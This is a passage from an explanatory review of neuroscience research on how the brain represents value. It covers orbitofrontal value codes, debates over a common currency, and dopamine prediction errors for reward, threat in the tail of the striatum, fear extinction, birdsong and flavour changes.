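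A newer analysis by Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), *Economic value in the brain*, pooled 24 auction studies with 731 participants. Willingness to pay correlated with activity in the left vmPFC and the ventral striatum on both sides, but also in three regions on the right, including the anterior insula, which Bartra and colleagues had linked to arousal. The auctions may explain the difference, because bids start at zero and a volunteer's arousal and valuation are therefore likely to rise together.

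These analyses show where value-related activity tends to appear. Bartra and colleagues measured how often studies agreed on a location but did not estimate the strength of the effect. They also left out physical pain and drugs, so the regions they identified may not represent a painful shock on the same scale as a meal.

Better evidence for a currency comes from people trading one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) argues against a common currency, but it acknowledges that activity in the rear part of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex follows the rate at which people exchange money for a look at an attractive face, or food for money. If the signals for faces and money were unrelated and merely overlapped in the same region, there would be no particular reason to expect activity there to match that rate.

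### General and specific values side by side

Overlap on a scan doesn't show that the same neurons respond to different goods. The smallest unit in a scan is typically a few millimetres across and contains many neurons. Some could respond to the value of food and others to the value of money, and the scan would still show one active spot.

In 2013, researchers looked beyond average activity by training a computer program to recognise patterns across many such units. Thirteen volunteers bid up to €4 on 120 items, split equally among food, sums of money and trinkets. The researchers trained the program to tell high bids from low bids for one type of item, then tested it on another. If the brain used unrelated codes for food and trinkets, training on food should not have helped with trinkets.

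In the upper part of the vmPFC, training carried over in all six combinations of one type for training and another for testing. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, it didn't. One area there had a pattern for the value of food that worked only for food, and an area further forward had one that worked only for trinkets. The researchers found no such area for money. The same arrangement appeared when they reanalysed scans from an earlier experiment. (Volunteers pressed no button for a bid of zero, so movement might have helped the program recognise low bids. With those trials left out, the shared code was still detectable, but only by a more lenient statistical standard.)

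The brain may well need both general and specific codes. The value of a food or drink changes with need, as it did for the mouse at the two spouts, so the brain has to represent what each item provides before it can compare them on one scale. The general code could then be a sum or summary of the specific ones, which the brain computes when it has to choose.

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used a similar method with 26 people, who chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery that they either saw on a screen or heard through headphones. A program trained on vmPFC activity from the seen lotteries could decode the value of the heard ones, and vice versa. Value could also be decoded from the visual cortex for seen lotteries only, and from the auditory cortex for heard lotteries only. The experiment shows that the vmPFC code for value is general across senses, but because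 the prize was always money, it did not test whether the code is general across kinds of reward.

Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded the value of the chosen option in opposite directions, some firing more as it rose and others firing less, so averaging them erased the signal. A brain scan also averages across neurons, so it could miss such a signal entirely. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that human scans often show value signals in the medial part of the region, while recordings in monkeys show them in the central part, and few fibres connect the two. They suggest several possible reasons, including distortion of the scanner signal and anatomical differences between the species, but they call the discrepancy puzzling.

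### Interfering with the signal

If choices depend on these values, disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex should disturb choice. Much of the evidence comes from a test in which a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between that food and another. Healthy monkeys switch to the other food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex switch much less, while damage to the medial part has no such effect. When choosing among foods, people with orbitofrontal damage also violate transitivity more often than healthy people.

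Milder interference supports the same conclusion. Weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the value of either offer, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off the lateral orbital area, part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex. The mice's exchange rates between juices then changed erratically and their choices became more variable. Mice had the same three groups of neurons as monkeys, but the neurons represented offers by spatial position in mice and by juice type in monkeys.

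Other experiments found less effect on choice. The finding in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) fits the results of lesions in monkeys. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of orbitofrontal lesions and inactivations as conflicting overall. It adds that the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus also represent subjective value and influence decisions.

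Monkeys with central orbitofrontal damage keep their basic food preferences and still learn which of two objects brings a reward. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as a sign that the region specialises in computing value. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, argue instead that the region probably doesn't supply values in general, because animals can choose well without it among outcomes they have already experienced. They favour the idea that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal needs when it has to infer something new, such as that a food it has just gorged on will no longer be pleasant. Testing animals' choices after they have eaten their fill of a food can't separate the two accounts, because the test requires both an inference and an updated value. On either account, animals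 can make many ordinary choices without orbitofrontal values.

### Choosing without overall values

Brain activity can also track value without representing it. In most of these tasks, people try to get the items they like best, so a region that tracked how well an item suited the current goal would look the same as one that tracked its value. Asking people to pick the item they like least would separate the two, because a disliked item would then suit the goal well while its value stayed low. Hayden and Niv list other quantities that rise with value, such as attention, arousal and the vigour of movement. They add that directing people's attention to an item can shift both their preferences and their orbitofrontal activity, even though the item is worth no more than before.

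Honeybees show how a group can choose well with only poor estimates of value. When a swarm looks for a new home, sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, but a scout typically checks three or four and estimates them badly. If a site seems good enough, the scout advertises it to the others. Sites then compete for supporters, and the outcome depends mostly on positive feedback. A scout's signal correlates with the site's quality, but nothing in the swarm adds up all 20 features. Hayden and Niv suspect that some "value neurons" resemble the scouts.

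People also use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat could combine rent, size and neighbourhood into one score for each flat, or compare rents first and look at size only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv, who draw on earlier work by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues among others, argue that many models of such shortcuts predict choices without computing an overall value. In laboratory studies where people choose what to look at, they tend to compare options feature by feature, which is not how one would compute a total for each option.

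*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) is the fullest reply so far. Sripada begins with the practical argument that a brain could hardly manage all its trade-offs without a common scale. With ten goods, for example, a chooser without one might need 45 separate comparisons, one for each pair, instead of ten values. If one food stopped being nourishing, the chooser would have to revise nine comparisons rather than one value. This is a good reason to expect a common scale when there are many goods and they change often, but a weaker one when a simple rule works nearly as well.

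Sripada concedes that a person who follows a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by their overall value. But the person has to pick a shortcut first, and people tend to pick ones that suit the problem. Sripada cites experiments by Lieder and Griffiths in which a model that learns the value of each strategy, weighing accuracy against time, predicted people's strategies better than three simpler models.

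The same reply applies to conflicts between systems. Suppose a planning system rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system only recommends B. These outputs have no common unit, but the brain can still compare how reliable each system has been in such situations and how much time and effort it takes, then choose which to follow on that basis. There is evidence that people do something like this. They plan more when accuracy earns a larger reward, but not when planning doesn't improve accuracy. This reply keeps a common scale, but the scale ranks strategies by accuracy and effort instead of comparing goods such as water and safety.

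Inconsistent choices raise a different problem for the idea of a single currency. Suppose an employer is equally drawn to two job candidates, one with a better personality and one with a better work ethic. A third candidate then applies who closely resembles the first. The third candidate takes support mostly from the first, so choices might shift from 50–50 to 25 percent for each of the two similar candidates and 50 percent for the one with the better work ethic. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that a single currency would set a constant trade-off between personality and work ethic, and that adding a candidate should not change it.

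Sripada answers that this refutes the economists' version, in which values only summarise consistent preferences, but does not rule out a neural mechanism. The employer's attention might move back and forth between the two qualities while evidence for each candidate builds up. Evidence would build up for the hard worker alone when attention is on work ethic, and for the two similar candidates together when it is on personality. With some noise, those two would split the wins between them. The choices would then be inconsistent even though the comparison uses one scale throughout.

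That defence is sound, but it weakens one argument for the scale. Economists had reason to posit a single scale because consistent choice implies one. If a neural scale can also produce inconsistent choices, consistency is no longer much evidence for it, and the case has to rest on models that make specific predictions. Sripada accepts this, names several such models, and describes the evidence as contested.

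### From choosing back to learning

Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. In a common type of algorithm, the actor-critic, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation and computes prediction errors. The actor stores tendencies to act, which the errors strengthen or weaken. Suppose four actions bring one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which earns the most juice possible, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

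People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. Palminteri and colleagues had volunteers learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Suppose the first pair were worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the second pair −0.25 and −0.75. When volunteers later chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second, even though on these figures it was worth 0.5 less on average. Hayden and Niv consider this incompatible with learned values. It is incompatible with absolute values, but a learner that stored each value relative to the average of its pair would value the first of these options at −0.25 and the second at 0.25, and would make the same mistake.

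Sripada replies that the actor-critic also uses a common currency, but earlier, during learning. To strengthen or weaken a tendency, the algorithm needs a single number for how well things went, and that number must already combine food, safety and everything else that counts as reward. The actor can then choose without using values. This is true of the standard algorithms, because their designers give them a single reward. It is true of the brain only if the brain's teaching signals also combine every kind of outcome into one number, and recordings of choice can't show whether they do.

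Some choices on a common scale involve no learned value for the option. In Shuster and Levy's experiment, a volunteer might hear "35 shekels" and "45 percent", which described a lottery, and choose between that lottery and a sure 10 shekels. The researchers calculated a lottery's subjective value as the chance of winning multiplied by the prize raised to a power, α, which reflects the person's attitude to risk. For someone with an α of 1, this lottery is worth 0.45 × 35 = 15.75, which is more than 10. For a cautious person with an α of 0.5, it is worth 0.45 × √35 ≈ 2.7, which is less than the sure option's √10 ≈ 3.2. Either person can value the lottery from its description without having played it before, so brain activity that tracks this value is weak evidence of which prediction errors the brain used to learn what money is worth.

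Even when an animal has learned the values from experience, a common scale does not reveal how it learned them. A monkey's chosen value cells would look the same whether it learned what grape and apple juice are worth from one shared error or from two separate ones.

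## Dopamine signals for threat, since 2009

### Punishment as negative reward

If the brain learns from one total, harm must count as a negative number in that total. Suppose a puff of air to the face is worth −1. A surprise puff produces an error of −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, so dopamine neurons should fire less. Once a mouse has learned that a tone predicts a puff, the neurons should fire less at the tone, and the puff should produce no error. If the experimenter then leaves out the puff, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, and the neurons should fire as they do for unexpected juice.

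Neurons that signalled errors about threat would do the reverse, because a puff is more threat than expected. Neurons that signalled only the strength of a stimulus would respond the same way whether or not it was expected.

| Event | Error about total reward | Error about threat | Strength of the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected water | rises | no change | rises slightly |
| Unexpected air puff | falls | rises | rises strongly |
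| Fully expected air puff | no change | no change | rises strongly |
| Expected air puff left out | rises | falls | no change |

Many recordings from the ventral striatum fit the idea of a single reward currency. Oleson and Cheer (2013), in *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, reported that cues for unpleasant events reduced dopamine release. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, review mouse recordings in which an air puff, a bitter taste and a missing reward all lowered the activity of dopamine fibres in this region.

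In 2009 Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka reported that some dopamine neurons fired for unpleasant events as well as for rewards, which does not fit the idea of a single reward signal. Most of these cells lay in the outer part of the substantia nigra, a midbrain region beside the VTA. Matsumoto and Hikosaka proposed that the cells signal motivational salience, or how much an event matters, whether good or bad. Such a signal could make an animal alert, but it could not teach the animal which events to approach and which to avoid, because it rises for both.

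Researchers also disagreed about whether ordinary reward neurons signal harm at all. Christopher Fiorillo argued in 2013, from recordings in monkeys, that they signal evidence for and against reward but not aversiveness, so the brain would need a second scale for harm. In 2016 Hideyuki Matsumoto and colleagues found that in the mouse VTA, the response to punishment depended on how much reward the setting offered. When rewards were scarce, punishment lowered firing, and the response to an odour that predicted both reward and punishment reflected the two combined. When rewards were plentiful, a short burst of firing came first and masked the dip. The neurons of an animal that gets frequent drinks during an experiment might therefore fire in a burst at an air puff even if they do combine reward and harm into a single total.

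### What excites the tail of the striatum

The clearest exception to the single reward currency is in the tail of the striatum. Its dopamine comes mostly from neurons at the outer edge of the substantia nigra. These neurons do not supply the rest of the striatum, the cortex or the amygdala. Watabe-Uchida, Uchida and their colleagues traced the inputs to eight groups of dopamine neurons, grouped by where they project. The ventral striatum was a major source of input to seven of the groups, but the group that projects to the tail received little from it. According to *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat memories* (2025), the amygdala, long associated with fear, has the main control over these neurons.

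Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, recorded from the fibres of these neurons in mice. Water had little effect on the fibres, whatever the amount. In an earlier experiment water had seemed to excite them, but the response shrank once a masking sound covered the noise of the water delivery. Air puffs and loud sounds excited the fibres, and stronger ones excited them more. Mice learn to avoid a bitter taste and a missing reward too, but neither excited the fibres, so the fibres don't signal bad outcomes in general. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida describe the signal as one of external threat.

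New smells, sights and sounds also excited the tail fibres. When a new odour came before water, these fibres responded strongly the first time, before the mouse could know what would follow, and the response faded over tens of trials. In the ventral striatum, such an odour produces no response at first, but a response develops as the mouse learns.

These findings show that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds differently from dopamine in the ventral striatum. To find out whether mice learn from the tail signal, researchers had to add or remove it.

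### Teaching mice to avoid

Menegas and colleagues trained mice to choose between a left and a right port for water. In some blocks of trials, they used light to activate dopamine fibres as the mouse received water on one side. Mice chose that side more often when the researchers activated fibres in the ventral striatum, but less often when they activated fibres in the tail of the striatum, even though that side still gave water.

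They then destroyed the tail's dopamine supply and made one side worse by adding an air puff or a bitter taste, or by giving less water. Normal mice shift away from the worse side in all three cases. Mice without tail dopamine no longer shifted away from the air puff, but they still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller drink. If the mouse learned from all three outcomes only through a drop in one shared total, damage to the teaching signal should have weakened learning from all three, so this result is some of the best evidence for a separate teaching signal. The timing of the stimulation also supports a separate signal, because the light came with the outcome and changed the mouse's later choices. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida add that they cannot completely rule out an effect on behaviour already under way.

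*Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018), a commentary on the experiments, described dopamine as influencing behaviour along at least two axes, value and threat. However, the tail signal might simply indicate a threat rather than a prediction error, which would shrink as the animal learned to predict the threat.

Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit…*. Male mice heard a tone five times, each followed by a mild foot shock. At first the tail fibres responded strongly to the shock and not to the tone. By the fifth pairing, they responded less to the shock and more to the tone, and the mice had begun to freeze when they heard it. In other mice the tones and shocks came at unrelated times, and the response to the tone did not grow. In well-trained mice, a shock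 without warning produced a larger response than one that followed the tone.

The response moved from the shock to the tone, as the response to juice moves to a light. But when the researchers left out the shock on a random half of trials, dopamine did not dip. The error on those trials should be about −0.5, so a small dip might be hard to see, especially in neurons that fire slowly. Still, the same general method does detect dips in the ventral striatum when water fails to arrive, and Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report no dip in the tail after a missing air puff either. They suggest that evolution favoured animals that do not quickly unlearn a danger. That is plausible, but without dips, tail dopamine carries at most the positive half of a TD error.

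Zafiri and colleagues also interfered with the signal in several ways:

- Mice that lost their tail dopamine before training froze less at the tone. Mice that lost it after training froze as much as healthy mice when tested three weeks later.
- The loss also weakened learning about a light that predicted shock. It had no detectable effect on learning to fear the box where shocks came, or on learning that a tone meant reward.
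- Silencing the fibres only while the shock was on weakened fear learning, and activating them during a weak shock strengthened it.

The first two results show that mice need these neurons to form the link between a cue and a shock, but not to remember it or act on it. The third shows that the effect is specific to the moment when a prediction error should occur.

One control result fits less well. When the researchers activated the fibres after the tone without giving a shock, the mice did not learn to fear the tone. In the TD equation, an artificial error of +1 should produce the same learning whether or not a real shock comes with it. This group had only four mice, and freezing may be a poorer measure than the choice between two ports, where activation alone was enough to change behaviour. But the result may also mean that tail dopamine strengthens learning about a harm that other circuits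 have to detect.

In fruit flies, fibres that carry information about odours pass through several compartments of a brain region called the mushroom body. Different dopamine neurons supply different compartments, some signalling punishment and others reward, and each can change the fibres' connections in its own compartment. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida think the mammalian striatum may be organised similarly, though they say it is unclear how many compartments it has or how sharp the boundaries are.

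### A first guess about danger

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also seems to help animals learn to be careful without first suffering an injury, which they might not survive. In experiments by Menegas and colleagues, mice that met a new object repeatedly approached it briefly and retreated, often for more than ten minutes. Mice without tail dopamine made the first few visits in the same way but then stayed longer each time. When the researchers used light to activate the tail dopamine fibres near a familiar object, mice went back to short visits and kept them short after the light was off, which is another sign of learning.

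In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) filmed 26 mice in an open arena with a new object. Every mouse began by approaching nose first, keeping its tail behind it. Some soon relaxed and let their tails come near the object, while others never did. Mice that spent little time near the object on the first day tended to do the same on later days. Mice that already knew the object but did not expect to find it there were cautious only briefly.

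To explain this pattern, Akiti and colleagues used a TD model that predicts threat instead of reward. The model gives a new object a positive threat value before the mouse has any experience of it, and the value is larger if the object is more conspicuous. This initial value is called a shaping bonus, after an older idea about novelty and reward.

Suppose the guess for the object is 1, nothing bad ever happens, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. The mouse passes through a spot near the object on its way there, and the spot starts with a threat value of 0. On each visit, the mouse makes one error when it reaches the object and another when it leaves unharmed:

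| Visit | Threat expected near the object | Threat expected at the object | Error on arrival | Error on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The threat that the mouse expects near the object rises before it falls. If the mouse stays away only when the expected threat exceeds 0.6, it keeps visiting and eventually learns that the object is harmless. But a mouse that starts with a guess of 1.5 expects a threat of 0.75 near the object after one visit, so it stays away and never learns that its guess was wrong. In the model, an ordinary learning rule and a slightly higher first guess can thus produce a lasting fear of new things. Akiti and colleagues also gave the model a measure of uncertainty, which accounts for the caution that every mouse showed at the start.

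The recordings fit the model in one respect. Across 15 mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the object spent less time near it and took longer to let their tails come close. Dopamine rose around the time of retreat, when the mouse was closest to the object. After the researchers adjusted for the number of earlier visits, the size of the response no longer correlated with how cautious the mouse was on that visit, but it still correlated with how cautious it was on the next. One would expect this if dopamine changes later behaviour more than it drives the current retreat.

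The model needs negative errors to lower its estimate of the threat, but dopamine in the tail does not dip when an expected air puff or shock fails to arrive, so unlearning may depend on another system. Akiti and colleagues built a second model, in which the tail predicts how surprising the object will be rather than how dangerous, and it reproduced similar behaviour. The filmed behaviour therefore doesn't show that the tail predicts threat.

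### Threat against water

In the monster experiment, a mouse has to pass a threat to reach water, so the two kinds of learning compete. Mice that had watched the monster charge on the first day usually avoided it the next day, even when it stood still. Mice that had never seen it move avoided the motionless monster much less. The first group had therefore learned to expect a threat when they saw the monster, without ever feeling pain.

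Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that tail dopamine rose strongly when a big monster charged, but not when a small one did, and mice avoided the big one more. Destroying the tail's dopamine supply did not affect how well mice collected water when no monster was present. With the monster there, these mice collected more water than healthy mice and did not learn to turn back early. They still ran home quickly after the monster moved, so they had noticed it. A drug that slows dopamine removal in the tail made mice more likely to avoid the small monster.

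The mice without tail dopamine already got past the monster to the water on the first trial, before they had any experience of it. Tail dopamine therefore probably affects what a mouse does in the moment as well as what it learns. The failure to develop early turning back is better evidence of a teaching signal than the overall drop in avoidance.

Two kinds of neuron in the tail receive the dopamine, called D1 and D2 after their receptors. Mice that lost their D1 neurons avoided the monster less. Mice that lost their D2 neurons avoided it about as much as healthy mice on the first day, but did not get better at reaching the water over the following days. Learning to get past a threat therefore seems to require activity in the D2 neurons, rather than just a fading memory of the threat. This fits with how the healthy mice kept hurrying home, which suggests they still expected trouble.

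The dopamine response also fades. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes an experiment in which Tsuruga and colleagues (2026) gave mice one odour before water, another before an air puff and a third before nothing. The mice learned to blink at the odour that preceded the puff, then blinked less as they got used to the puff. They also began to anticipate the water earlier. Over the same period, the tail dopamine response to the puff shrank. When the researchers used light to prevent this decline, mice were slower to get used to the puff and sought the water less effectively. A separate threat signal can thus interfere with reward-seeking without carrying any information about reward.

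Green and colleagues compared the two dopamine systems in the monster task and found that their roles overlap. Mice that lost the dopamine supply to the ventral striatum were worse at pursuing distant water. They were also worse at avoiding the threat, in much the same way as mice that lost tail dopamine. This is likely because ventral dopamine tracks progress toward the shelter as well as toward water. An error about total value could therefore teach a mouse to flee, since reaching safety has value. Worse avoidance after a loss of dopamine is thus not enough to identify a special threat system. The tail is distinctive because mice that lose dopamine there still pursue water normally.

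The tail recordings from the same task also raise doubts about whether the signal is an error. A TD error about threat should be large while a mouse is getting closer to a monster and vanish if the mouse then stands still, because the mouse's prediction has stopped changing. Tail dopamine instead tracked the monster's position relative to the mouse. Dopamine in the fear experiments behaved more like an error signal, perhaps because a tone and a shock happen at distinct moments, while a monster stays in view.

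### Threat, or just intensity?

Loud sounds, strong air puffs and big monsters are all intense stimuli, but a bitter taste is not. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum might therefore signal physical intensity rather than danger.

Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, developed this idea for dopamine in general. In seven thirsty mice, they measured dopamine simultaneously in the dorsal striatum, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The mice had learned that a tone meant water. On some trials no water followed the tone, and on others an air puff came instead of the water or without warning.

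When a reward was missing or replaced by an air puff, mice licked less at the next tone, as if both outcomes had been disappointing. A missing reward lowered dopamine in the two striatal regions, but the air puff raised it in all four regions. Both outcomes brought dopamine below its resting level in only 4 of 50 recordings.

Bouchard and colleagues modelled each response as a weighted sum of stimulus intensity and reward prediction error. If a region gives intensity a weight of 0.7 and the error a weight of 0.5, an air puff with an intensity of 1 and an error of −1 produces a small rise, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A missing reward with the same error has no intensity, so it produces a dip of 0.5. A region can therefore respond positively to an air puff while still carrying a prediction error about total reward.

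In the fitted model, intensity had a similar weight in all four regions, while the error had more weight in the striatal regions than in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. A rise in dopamine at an unpleasant event is therefore not necessarily a threat signal. The evidence is limited mostly by the choice of events. The air puff was both the most intense outcome and the one with the most negative error, so the effects of intensity and error were hard to separate. When the researchers set the error for punishment to zero, the differences between regions stayed much the same. This strengthens the regional comparison, but it also means that the model barely depends on whether a puff counts as negative reward. The model also accounted reliably for tail dopamine in a smaller, supplementary set of recordings.

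Intensity alone doesn't explain what Zafiri and colleagues found. The response to the tone grew from the first pairing to the fifth even though the loudness stayed the same, and it grew only when the tone predicted the shock. The response to the shock was also smaller when there was a warning, although the shock was equally strong. But the signal could well start with intensity. Akiti and colleagues suggest that the brain uses a stimulus's physical strength as a quick estimate of how dangerous it may be, then corrects the estimate with experience. On this view, intensity replaces r in the threat equation, and the two explanations become largely the same.

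Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two regions in *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*. Mice spent about 56 percent of their time in one of two compartments when it was quiet, but about 31 percent when it was noisy. Bursts of loud noise raised dopamine in the tail and lowered it in the accumbens. In 6 of the 15 mice, accumbens dopamine jumped at the first burst before falling, but not at later ones. The steady fall would be expected if accumbens dopamine reflected a total that counts unpleasant noise as negative reward. The noise was equally intense for both regions, so they must process it differently.

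That result is hard to reconcile with the rise that Bouchard and colleagues saw in the accumbens after an air puff. The plentiful rewards in their task could have produced an early burst that hid a dip, as in the mouse VTA recordings from 2016. Location may also matter, since *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (2022), a review, describes dopamine fibres in the lower part of the accumbens that respond to unpleasant events and the cues for them. Because these fibres also respond to rewards, the review concludes that they probably signal salience rather than aversiveness.

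A 2025 modelling paper challenges the case for separate systems in another way. *Optimal composition of multiple value functions allows efficient, safe and stable dopamine-mediated learning* proposes that dopamine serves one revised goal, total reward minus a penalty for departing from default behaviour. In simulations, this change reproduced the threat errors in the tail and the errors about actions that other researchers have found there. If that is right, a threat signal that looks separate could come from a single goal that combines reward with this penalty. But the model would still have to explain how damage to the tail's dopamine input can abolish learning from an air puff while sparing learning from a bitter taste.

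### When an expected shock does not come

The last row of the first table is the most demanding test of a single total, because reward neurons should fire when an expected punishment doesn't come. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning by signaling the omission of expected aversive outcomes*, trained mice to fear a cue and then stopped giving the shock. Dopamine neurons in the VTA fired at the moment the shock should have come, but only early on, while its absence was still a surprise. The response correlated strongly with how well the mice learned that the cue was now safe. It cannot be explained as a signal of stimulus strength, because there was no stimulus when the neurons fired.

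The brain seems to learn about harm from two dopamine signals. In the VTA, the absence of an expected shock counts as a gain, so harm and reward share a scale there. In the tail, a shock produces a positive signal, but the absence of an expected shock produces no clear change. A mouse could learn about a danger partly from tail dopamine and learn from VTA dopamine that the danger has passed. This would explain how it can unlearn a fear even though the tail lacks negative errors.

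In *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, Nio, Pais Pereira and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in people. Forty-three volunteers lay in a powerful brain scanner on three days. On the first day, one of two shapes, a square or a diamond, always came with an electric shock to the hand. On the second day, the shocks stopped. On the third, the researchers tested whether the fear had returned, brought back some of the shocks and then stopped them again.

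In all four phases in which expected shocks did not come, the VTA was more active after the first few missing shocks than after the safe shape. The researchers also estimated the prediction error on each trial by fitting a learning model to the average sweat response of the 43 volunteers. On the second day, activity in the VTA and the cerebellum rose with the estimated error. On the third day, the VTA showed only weaker trends. Activity in the two regions also seemed to be linked during the missing shocks, though the result was only a trend with one of the two methods used.

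The resemblance to the mouse results is encouraging, and Nio and colleagues cite rodent experiments in which blocking the dopamine signal prevented this kind of safety learning. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025), a review, also reports that dopamine rises when an attempt to avoid harm turns out better than expected. But the scans cannot show that a missing shock was rewarding. The VTA was also active when the shock came and when the threatening shape appeared, and Nio and colleagues say they cannot tell a positive reward prediction error from surprise. A scan also averages over many neurons, so it could not show whether the same cells responded to the shock and to its absence.

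## Errors about events and actions without reward, since 2016

### Wrong notes

A threat signal, like a food signal, still concerns something good or bad for the animal. Since 2016, researchers have also reported dopamine prediction errors about events that bring neither food nor harm. Some of the earliest evidence came from singing birds.

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by copying an adult, without being given food for singing correctly. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded from the VTA of 26 finches. On about 44 percent of the occasions when a bird sang one particular syllable, chosen at random, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, so that the bird seemed to hear itself sing a wrong note. Of the 125 neurons recorded, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by about 75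 percent after a distorted syllable and rose by about 77 percent after an undistorted one. When a silent bird heard recordings of its own song, the same neurons responded no differently to distorted and undistorted versions, so they weren't just reacting to an unpleasant noise.

In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the often-distorted syllable and 0.8 from the other. Clean versions should then produce errors of 0.5 and 0.2, and firing rose by 67 and 22 percent, close to the same ratio. Distorted versions should produce errors of −0.5 and −0.8, but firing fell by about the same amount for both, 59 and 63 percent. Bayer and Glimcher saw a similar limit in monkeys, whose neurons could not fire much less when a reward fell short.

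Birds also seem to learn from the signal. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which researchers stimulated these dopamine fibres whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher.

The calculation above is the ordinary reward prediction error, with r standing for a correct note. *Correctness is its own reward* treats song learning similarly. The bird compares what it hears with a memory of the adult's song, and its brain generates the reward. If so, a reward can come from inside the brain, but the finch results don't require a new kind of error. A later experiment from the same laboratory is consistent with this explanation. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, when a female answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own singing, and responded to her call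 instead. The neurons may signal errors about whatever the bird is pursuing at that moment.

### A change of flavour

To find an error that isn't about reward, researchers had to surprise an animal without making the outcome better or worse. Suppose a rat likes chocolate and vanilla milk equally and expects one drop of chocolate. A brain that predicted each flavour separately would make these errors:

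| What the rat gets | Error about chocolate | Error about vanilla | Error about value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drop of chocolate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One drop of vanilla | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Two drops of chocolate | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Because each drop is worth 1, the value error is the sum of the two flavour errors. The brain could therefore work out the value error from the flavour errors, but not the reverse, because the value error is zero whether or not the flavour changed.

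Knowing a reward's flavour is useful when the value of that flavour changes, just as separate values for food and water helped the mouse at the two spouts. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* argues that the brain therefore needs teaching signals about the features of rewards. Researchers call these signals identity errors or sensory prediction errors.

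Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features of Expected Rewards*, looked for such errors by giving rats chocolate and vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally. Dopamine neurons that signalled ordinary reward errors when the amount of milk changed also responded when only the flavour changed. The recordings came from single neurons, so both responses occurred in the same cells rather than in separate cells in the same region.

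The result can be reconciled with the monkey experiment by Lak and colleagues, in which pictures of equal value produced indistinguishable responses even when they signalled different juices. Those monkeys saw the pictures one at a time and had no particular reason to expect one juice over the other, so each juice was about equally surprising and the experiment could not have revealed an identity error. Takahashi and colleagues, by contrast, first let the rats form a specific expectation and then violated it.

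Later recordings suggest that the burst of firing after a change of flavour carries more information than the mere fact that something had changed, which would not help a rat learn what to expect next time. In rats, the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons showed which event the animal had mispredicted, and scans of the human midbrain contained similar information. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite experiments in which dopamine signals determined whether rats learned about a reward's features.

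Both flavours of milk are still rewards, though. A brain could have one error for chocolate reward and another for vanilla reward, and a neuron that responded more strongly to one of these errors would respond to the switch. Dudhabhate and Costa accept that theories with several parallel value predictions can explain these identity errors, but they see a stronger challenge in learning that involves no reward.

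### Learning that one sound follows another

Psychologists have studied such learning since the 1930s with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. In one version, it has three stages:

1. A rat hears sound A followed by sound B, and at other times sound C followed by sound D. No food arrives.
2. Sound B now comes before food, and sound D comes before nothing.
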